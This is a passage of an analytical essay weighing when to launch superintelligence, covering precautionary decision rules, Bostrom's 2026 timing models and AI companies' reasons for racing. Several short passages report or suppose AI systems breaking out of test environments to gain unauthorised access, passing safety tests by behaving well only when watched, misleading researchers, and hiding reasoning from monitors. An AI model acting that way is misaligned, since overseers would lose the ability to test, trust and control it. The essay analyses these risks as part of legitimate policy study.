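
| Condition for using maximin | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
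|---|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably | Met | Met, though people offer guesses |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Mostly met | Disputed |
| The riskier option could have an unacceptable outcome | Met | Met |
| The danger is realistic | Met, according to most experts who have studied it | Disputed |

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. We would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, but many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that superintelligence might bring. Gardiner's conditions also imply that the outcome caution guarantees must be acceptable, and someone with a fatal illness may not think it is.

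The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary, because treating unknown outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same answers wherever the rule applies. In the earlier gamble on mirror bacteria, success adds only 1 to a world worth 100. At even odds the gamble is worth 50.5, less than the existing 100, so maximising expected value also favours declining. If success were worth 1,000, the gamble would be worth 500 and maximising expected value would favour accepting, but people would then care about the gain and Gardiner's rule would not apply. Gardiner's defenders reply that the even odds are made up. They have a good point, because dividing up the outcomes differently would change the odds.

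Other critics doubt that Gardiner found the core of precaution. Mariam Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that a varied set of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than his single principle.

### What waiting costs

Cowen denied that staying put is safe, which the arguments for giving ruin extra weight usually assume. Suppose the world is worth 100 but has a 10 percent chance of destroying itself without AI, so staying put is worth 90. If success with AI would remove that danger and produce a world worth 200, the project breaks even at a 45 percent chance of success instead of 50. With square-root values, the break-even chance falls from about 71 percent to 64. If AI leaves the danger as it was, both options lose a tenth of their value and the break-even chance does not change.

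Missed benefits can also be irreversible. Roughly 60 million people die every year, and someone who dies a year before a cure arrives can never benefit from it. Munthe includes delayed benefits in what he calls the "price of precaution", along with the cost of further research and any danger that the research creates. Maximin gives no weight to such losses when they fall short of the worst case.

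The *minimax regret* rule does count missed gains. A person's regret is the gap between the result they got and the best result they could have had in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the 100/200/0 gamble, going ahead and failing brings a regret of 100, and so does declining a project that would have succeeded. The two options therefore tie, and the rule favours going ahead if the prize exceeds 200. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret to maximin for decisions about the environment. Hansson disagreed, because he thinks that being cautious means avoiding the worst outcome.

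Some philosophers hold that a government's duty not to cause harm is stronger than its duty to provide benefits. On that view, deaths caused by an AI the government approved would count for more than deaths it could have prevented by approving one sooner. This fits Hansson's objection to endangering people without their consent. But patients who die while the developers wait have not consented to the delay either.

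Extinction still differs from a long wait, because people who die waiting are survived by others. How much that matters depends on how much weight future generations deserve, a question that also affects Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence. For people thinking only of their own lives, age and health matter more. An 80-year-old with heart disease and a healthy 20-year-old could accept the same forecasts and still disagree about how long to wait.

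## Nick Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to quantify what would be lost by delaying superintelligence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI might kill everyone, and much of his earlier work gave enormous weight to people who might live in the distant future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only what would be best for people alive today, and finds that they would often gain from an early launch, even at a high risk of killing them all.

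Bostrom's 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it seems, since it adds calculations to an argument already in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of that book, notes that concern for present people "favors speed", because they will probably die within a century unless technology saves them.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. His patient has severe heart disease and can expect to live only a few more months. The chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. An operation might kill the patient at once, or it might bring many years of better health. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly this position, since they will all die within decades even if nobody builds superintelligence. He makes this point in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If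 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine will keep everyone's annual chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

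Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The general formula also allows life to get better as well as longer. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone whose yearly chance of dying stays at m lives 1/m years on average, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

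x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after success were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97 to nearly 99 percent. In the case where people gain only 20 years, it would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

An average doesn't show how unequally the extra years are shared. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got the longer lives. Suppose one person in 100 lived another 1,400 years and the other 99 still had 40. The average would be about 54 years, and the limit would fall to about 25 percent.

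### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. Bostrom assumes in his next model that the risk falls by a fixed fraction every year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by five percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people die during that year, but they had only an even chance of benefiting from a launch, so the loss is equivalent to only about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each later year brings a smaller cut, because the remaining risk is smaller, and the people who die that year lose a better chance of benefiting. The gain and the loss balance after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

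The formula for the best waiting time, t, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the starting risk, ln is the natural logarithm and r is the rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a tenth a year. If t comes out negative, the best time is now.

The best wait is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, waiting less than two years is enough. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is better, because waiting loses more lives than it saves. The same formula gives different answers for old and young people. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone with five years left to live should want a launch today, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

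Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose, and often less time to wait, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner than the averages suggest. This would change if a life were complete at about 70 and further years added little, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

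Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages, starting with discounting, which means counting future years for less than present ones. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today, so most of the 1,400 years hardly matter. Discounting makes a far bigger difference than Bostrom suggests in his summary. In the choice between today and never, it cuts the limit from 97 to 44 percent. He doesn't give the 44 percent figure, but it follows from his formulas.

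Next he assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, which favours an earlier launch. Then he adds risk aversion by letting each extra year of life add less value than the one before. The table shows the best waiting time when the starting risk is 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Length of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
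|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The waits differ little between versions of the calculation when safety research goes well, but a lot when it goes badly. If the risk falls by a tenth a year, even the cautious version in the last column has people wait more than eight years and then launch with about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

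### What a very long life is worth

Bostrom's calculation accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He values a life in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, based on health economics studies that mostly put the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85.

A simpler calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows how much the exponent matters. Leave out discounting and go back to the choice between launching today and never. If the value of a life grows as years to the power a, the highest risk worth taking is

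1 − (40/1,400)ᵃ

| Exponent | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 times | 97% |
| 0.74 | 14 times | 93% |
| 0.5 | 6 times | 83% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 times | 30% |

Within the range that health economists have measured, the limit stays between 90 and 95 percent. It falls to 30 percent only if someone believes that 1,400 more years would be worth just 1.4 times as much as 40. Some people may believe that. The studies concerned ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for a life many times longer than anyone has lived.

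The economist Charles Jones showed in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, that the shape of the curve matters more when the gain is money. He imagined a planner who can run advanced AI for any number of years. In his main example, each year of AI makes everyone 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction.

Jones valued a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner should start. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them relative to staying alive. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

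How long the planner runs AI depends on the curve. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, the planner runs it for 40 years. If people survive, they end up about 55 times richer, but the total chance of extinction is about one in three. On a steeper curve, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them, instead of half. The planner stops after about four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should not start on either curve, because the loss from the risk is 12 percent and the gain is still 10 percent.

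Bostrom and Jones differ mainly because they assume different benefits from AI. More money may be of little use to a rich person, but Bostrom's calculation counts extra years of life. He notes that Jones's planner also accepts much more danger once AI can lower death rates. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends on superintelligence greatly extending people's lives, since general prosperity is a much weaker reason.

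### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that people could launch today. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after someone builds a system capable enough to launch. They could then examine that system, watch how it behaves under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

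In one version of this model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk is 50 percent when the system first exists, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 26 percent. If it starts at 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years, and the risk at launch is still about 32 percent.

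Those pauses end exactly when the assumed progress slows down. The first two periods total 1.3 years, and the first three total 6.3 years. The advice to pause briefly therefore follows largely from the schedule Bostrom chose. His reasons for the schedule are sensible, but it is still a guess, and a system clever enough to help with safety research might also be clever enough to mislead the researchers.

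If safety research is most productive after the system exists, it can make sense to build the system sooner. In Bostrom's model, when the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to get to the system quickly and then proceed with care.

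Pausing is harder if several companies have followed the advice to race first. Bostrom says the leading developer is a few months ahead, so a company that pauses for 1.3 years could be overtaken within about four months. In his models, one decision-maker controls both the race and the pause, so this problem doesn't arise.

The best length for the pause also depends on how many people are dying before launch. If death rates doubled because AI had made the world more dangerous, a shorter pause would be better. If researchers found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, people could wait longer. When Bostrom lowers the death rate before launch to the level he expects after it, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he admits it could postpone the best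 launch date considerably. This is a serious gap, because the argument for hurrying depends on people having no other way to avoid dying of old age.

### Tests that turn a date into a policy

In the models above, the decision-maker knows the starting risk, but in Bostrom's last model it is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test every time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe nearly always fails.

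Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. If researchers tested the system immediately, a pass would lower the estimate to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent, because a safe system is much more likely to pass than a dangerous one. Bostrom says such tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing them, instead of setting a date in advance. In the version where the system already exists and progress slows to 5 percent a year, a system with a true starting risk of 1 percent launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with a risk of 99 percent launches after almost nine.

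Tests do not always make the launch safer. In one scenario, they delay it by a year and a half on average and cut the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they bring it forward by two years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because people who are more confident in a system have less reason to wait.

All this requires tests that a dangerous system cannot pass just by behaving well while it is being tested, which is harder to ensure once models can recognise tests. Passing every test in this way would not make a system safer, but Bostrom's decision-maker would become more confident after each one. Bostrom himself adds that people must be willing to stop if a test goes badly.

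### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless, and people would then be less willing to pause when it mattered. If governments exempted military work, AI development might move into secret programmes with less oversight. Companies might keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A global ban strict enough to work might need oppressive enforcement. A short pause might become permanent, especially if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

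Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause by a single leading company, because it would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But the pause would therefore be short, at least while the leader is only months ahead.

One commenter replied that much of this list describes pauses that fail, such as one that drives the work underground, and so does not count against a pause that works. That is fair, but someone deciding whether to support a pause has to consider the kind of pause, and the kind of launch, they are likely to get. Bostrom's models assume a fairly well-run launch, in which a careful decision-maker waits until the best moment. Comparing an ideal launch with a bungled pause would unfairly favour launching. Bostrom does not quite do this, since he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

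### The people Bostrom leaves out

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores future generations. A heart patient who dies in surgery may leave children behind, but nobody would outlive a failed launch.

Bostrom left that version of the calculation for later work, but his timing formula is easy to adapt. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and that a successful launch would remove those dangers. The loss from each year of waiting then falls from 2.5 percent to 0.1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from nine years to about 38, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to just under 1 percent.

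People who care about both themselves and the future would fall somewhere in between. One commenter calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

Concern for the future does not rule out every gamble. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be reasonable for humanity as a whole. He was also worried to find that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept an even higher risk.

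Another commenter asked readers to apply Bostrom's reasoning to earlier generations. If an alchemist in the year 1000 had an elixir with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, the simple formula implies that people should have used it. They would probably all have died, and then nobody born since would have existed. It is hard to accept that using it would have been right, even if it raised their own life expectancy.

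Häggström's second complaint is that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, and mostly ignores what they want. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'. But many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and nothing in the calculation offsets that wish. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

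Bostrom replied to readers who raised similar points in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, though he has not answered Häggström directly. He said he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but he thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

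Bostrom also denied that the first model shows a 97 percent risk to be "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it ignores how the years are distributed and whether later ones are worth less. One reader had pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, killing 97 percent of people for certain would be just as good, provided the remaining 3 percent lived another 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable. They also mean that life expectancy alone cannot settle the question, although the comparison with surgery encourages readers to think it can.

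The worst outcome in the calculation is death, which counts as zero. Another commenter feared that a few people might use a superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures could be worse than death, all the limits would be lower.

### Would an AI civilisation count?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disputes the argument from future generations. The argument is that even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a long wait, because extinction would destroy an enormous future, while a delay would only postpone it slightly. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that leaves nothing alive, but he argues that an AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilisation, with a great many minds whose lives went well.

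A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, would then have no obvious reason to prefer a human future. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But if those people are the main concern, the benefits they would miss by waiting count too. He thinks delay makes sense for them if the risk is high, for example above 50 percent, and going faster makes more sense if it is below about 15 percent.

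His critics answer that nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, or whether their lives would be worth living. Barnett replies that an AI civilisation might also be better than a human one. These scenarios are again symmetric, but even if a better and a worse civilisation were equally likely, a utilitarian who cares about the very long run would lose little by waiting a few decades to find out, but could not bring humanity back after choosing wrongly.

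Barnett is right that many people who want a delay care about humanity in particular. This preference is a problem only for those who claim to be strict utilitarians. Most people aren't strict utilitarians, and they don't need a utilitarian theory to object to their own species being replaced.

### The Faust parameter and repeated risk

Scott Aaronson chose a much lower limit than Bostrom's. He called the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development their "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. His own was 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson argued that humanity faces so many other threats that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a risk of that size.

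Aaronson has also estimated a 2 percent chance that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, which is a forecast and not a limit. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes about his "rigorous" method. He took the geometric mean of about 50 percent, which his most worried friends might think sane, and about 0.1 percent, which his other friends might.

With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. That chance is more than 6,000 times the limit of three in a million attributed to Arthur Compton. Häggström names no limit of his own, but says it would be far below the current risk, which he puts at 10 percent or more. He compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Nobody's life depends on those five minutes, so the comparison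 leaves out what makes Bostrom's argument attractive. The driver also asks his passengers before taking the risk, which the AI companies do not.

Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately, because small risks add up over many releases. Assuming that each release carries its own independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving n of them is

0.98ⁿ

The chance of avoiding catastrophe is just over 50 percent after 34 releases and about 49 percent after 35, at which point catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

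Real risks may not be independent. If the models were all safe or all dangerous depending on one shared factor, such as whether their common training method was flawed, the total risk could be much closer to 2 percent.

Bostrom's models treat the launch as a single event, although he notes that it may be gradual. He compares it to one operation that either cures the patient or kills them. If superintelligence instead arrives through a long series of releases, people may face the risk many times before they get the benefits.

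## Why AI companies go ahead with what they do not fully understand, 2023 to 2026

Several companies are racing to build superintelligence, and none of them can decide alone when it will first appear, unlike the one careful decision-maker in Bostrom's models. The companies' leaders admit that they do not fully understand what they are making, and they have published their reasons for making it anyway.

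### What the companies say they do not know

OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The company had used much smaller models to forecast, accurately, how well GPT-4 would predict text overall. It could not forecast every specific ability this way, and it warned that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models.

The admissions of 2026 go further. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "powerful AI" might be only one or two years away. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and running as millions of copies. He conceded that it might take much longer, that the dangers he described might never materialise, and that there might be others he had not considered. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei wrote that the way AI systems generalise from their training has "over and over again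 proved mysterious and unpredictable".

Amodei used this as a reason to distrust people who predict disaster from theory. Häggström replied that if practical experience shows the theory will fail in humanity's favour, Amodei should explain how. Unpredictability alone doesn't show this, because a system that surprises its makers can turn out either safer or more dangerous than they expected.

That July more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the letter warned progress might become too fast for people to understand the new systems or keep them under control. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic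 researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that companies must slow down. He feared that more capable models with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, and he saw AI speeding up the development of its own successors.

LA-602 also admits doubts, but it first calculates why a nuclear explosion should not ignite the atmosphere. AI companies have no such calculation for superintelligence. They also can't claim they were surprised, as one of the barge owners in Learned Hand's harbour cases could, because they wrote many of the warnings themselves. Their defence therefore depends on whether their reasons for going ahead are good enough.

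### The argument that others would build it anyway

Amodei argues that if careful companies refused to build advanced AI, people would either lose its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Bostrom tried to quantify those benefits. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, his review of Amodei's January essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei flatly states that others will go ahead regardless.

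Compton and Oppenheimer reasoned in much the same way about Germany, and they were mistaken about how far the Germans had got. Amodei's premise is better supported, because rival AI companies sell their products openly. But even if someone else will build a dangerous technology, that doesn't show that one more builder makes it safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. In his view, a careful company can therefore make its own systems safer and also draw its competitors into what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more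 interested in the practice.

He also admits that although a leading company has the most influence over its rivals, being ahead "accelerates the field". His argument works only if the careful company's presence lowers the total risk more than the added speed raises it.

Some invented numbers illustrate what this requires. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, a rival will build superintelligence with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The careful company's system would carry a 20 percent chance, and if the company joins the race, it is as likely as the rival to finish first. The average risk then falls to 25 percent. But competition also makes both companies rush. If rushing adds two percentage points to the risk of each system, the average risk is 27 percent, and joining still helps. If it adds eight, the average risk is 33 percent, and the careful company should have stayed out.

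The rival may also learn from its competitor. If the careful company's example takes four points off the rival's risk, the benefit before counting the hurry grows from five points to seven. In general, joining lowers the risk if

q × (R − r) + (1 − q) × e > s

Here q is the chance that the careful company finishes first, R is the rival's risk, and r is the careful company's own. Copying good practices lowers the rival's risk by e, and going faster raises everyone's risk by s.

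Nobody has reliable values for any of these. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and he writes that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His recruitment story is some evidence that e is above zero, though a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Pressure can also work in the other direction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists several gaps between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct, including its February 2026 decision to abandon a voluntary safety commitment.

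A company that has sped up AI development by competing will also find it hard to restore the lost time by delaying its own work. Anthropic delayed one pretraining run, the first main stage of building a model, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thinks the true delay was slightly longer. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. If it kept doing so, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later. Both estimates come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain. Amodei's argument holds only if the other benefits of Anthropic's presence outweigh whatever time has been lost to its competition and not restored by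 such delays.

Anthropic is also judging its own case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A self-interested argument can still be sound. But the Ethyl Corporation also had sincere-sounding reasons for selling leaded petrol, and the government made the mistake of leaving the checking to Ethyl.

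### A reason every competitor can use

Suppose both companies in the example care only about avoiding catastrophe, and each believes it is the more careful one. The table gives the chance of catastrophe as either company would estimate it.

| | The other company holds back | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 15% | 30% |
| We race | 12% | 27% |

The right-hand column repeats the earlier example, with hurrying adding two percentage points of risk. In the left-hand column, both systems are safer because there is more time. If both companies hold back, each puts its own risk at 10 percent and the other's at 20, for an average of 15. If only one races, it is sure to finish first, and it thinks its slightly hurried system would have a 12 percent risk.

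Racing seems to each company to cut the risk by three points, whatever the other does. So both race and face a risk that each puts at 27 percent, when it could have been 15 percent if both had held back. This can happen even if neither is greedy or reckless. At most one of them can be right that it is the more careful company, and if they are equally careful, the race has gained nothing in safety to offset the lost time.

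Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic was racing to build advanced AI first because it believed itself to be the only responsible company, according to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026).

An agreement would let both companies hold back. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow AI down, though he thought this would be hard to get. The host, Reed, quotes him in a summary of the interview as saying that company chiefs want only steps they don't have to take alone. That preference is sensible for a chief who is certain that the others will race, but it also means that no company slows down first.

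In *Against SURA* (October 2026), Scott Alexander says he would most like a worldwide pause, preferably lasting decades. If governments fail to agree on one, he wants the most careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop at the last moment and use the time their lead gives them for safety research. A careful company that had stopped years earlier would no longer have that lead. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but can't think of a better one for that situation.

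Three days later, Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of stopping alone. In Irving's version, one company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable and moves the staff to alignment or to improving its products. It invites others to join and resumes training if they don't. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would test the belief that the others will race whatever happens, which companies now treat as a fact. Irving warns that getting companies to promise to pause if others do is not simply easier than asking them to pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a milder form of the same problem, since somebody must decide when the others have failed to follow.

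A conditional pause still looks like a reasonable experiment for a company with a lead of several months, but a company only days ahead would have much less to offer and more reason to wait for the others.

### Studying the strongest systems

Another reason for going ahead is that researchers can't learn to control advanced AI without having some to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models.

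This is a good argument against some early pauses, and it fits the earlier calculation, in which a delay is worse than acting at once if nobody learns anything from it. But it also supports stopping now. If researchers can learn so much from today's models, they don't need stronger ones until they have learned it. Amodei similarly believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, though he wants to slow the work rather than halt it.

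The argument can also justify going on for ever, since the next model will always resemble superintelligence more closely than the last. At some point the extra realism stops being an advantage, because the model may be able to mislead the people studying it, which a dangerous germ cannot do. One researcher told Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Mills also reports that the more advanced models show less of their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to check.

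Research does not make anyone safer if the company will carry on regardless of the results. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in the paper only for himself, distinguishes between progress in safety, the ability to judge how large the risk is, and the ability to hold development back. Access to a strong model may help with the first two, but the third depends on competitors, investors and governments, which a better laboratory does little to change.

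TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving* describes how slowly alignment research advanced compared with the models themselves during Irving's eight years in the industry. Irving thought alignment was solvable, but he said that even companies that wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure were badly placed to do it.

### Low risk today

The companies can also say that the models people use now are not about to kill anyone. Their worried employees mostly agree. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) stresses that nobody was describing an imminent threat of that kind. Thompson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

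That is a fair defence of continuing to sell an existing model but a poor one of training the next, because a model's good record is weak evidence of how a more capable successor will behave. It also leaves out unreleased models. Mills's sources told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public could use, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

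A policy of waiting for clearer evidence of danger may also leave little time to respond. In January 2026 Amodei recommended limited rules while people learned whether stronger ones were needed. He thought much more drastic action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone then had. By September he was writing that companies had to slow down, with government help. One of the best-informed people in the industry had changed his mind about the pace in eight months, and legislation often takes longer than that. He was right to change his mind when the evidence changed, but if the danger can grow this fast, a strong response should be prepared before the evidence arrives.

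### The warnings of autumn 2026

Coxon resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web, he thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision by themselves.

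Hubinger publicly agreed with his departing colleague. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, over five times the limit Aaronson set for himself. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing very capable models, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

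Critics say that such warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds valuable and heavy regulation might protect the companies already in the lead. Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. That is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong. Hubinger's figure is also a personal guess about something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the chance far lower, some of them near zero.

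The producers of leaded petrol said it was safe, and outsiders raised the alarm. At Anthropic, by contrast, the people raising the alarm help make the product and have seen versions that outsiders haven't. Their warnings therefore deserve more weight than an outsider's, though they may also share assumptions that an outsider would question.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to share much the same fear, but one left and the other stayed. The test for a careful company also applies to individual employees. Someone who improves pretraining directly speeds up the race, so the case for leaving is fairly strong. A safety researcher speeds it up less, and a replacement might do the work worse. Alexander uses this kind of reasoning to argue that not every employee worried about alignment should quit. The distinction between the two roles isn't sharp, because safety work also makes models easier to sell.

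Irving (2026) went further in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October. He put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent and called for a pause now. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK institute, and he now leads the science at Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He did not claim the number was precise. He used it to express that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to remain so until it is too late to change course.

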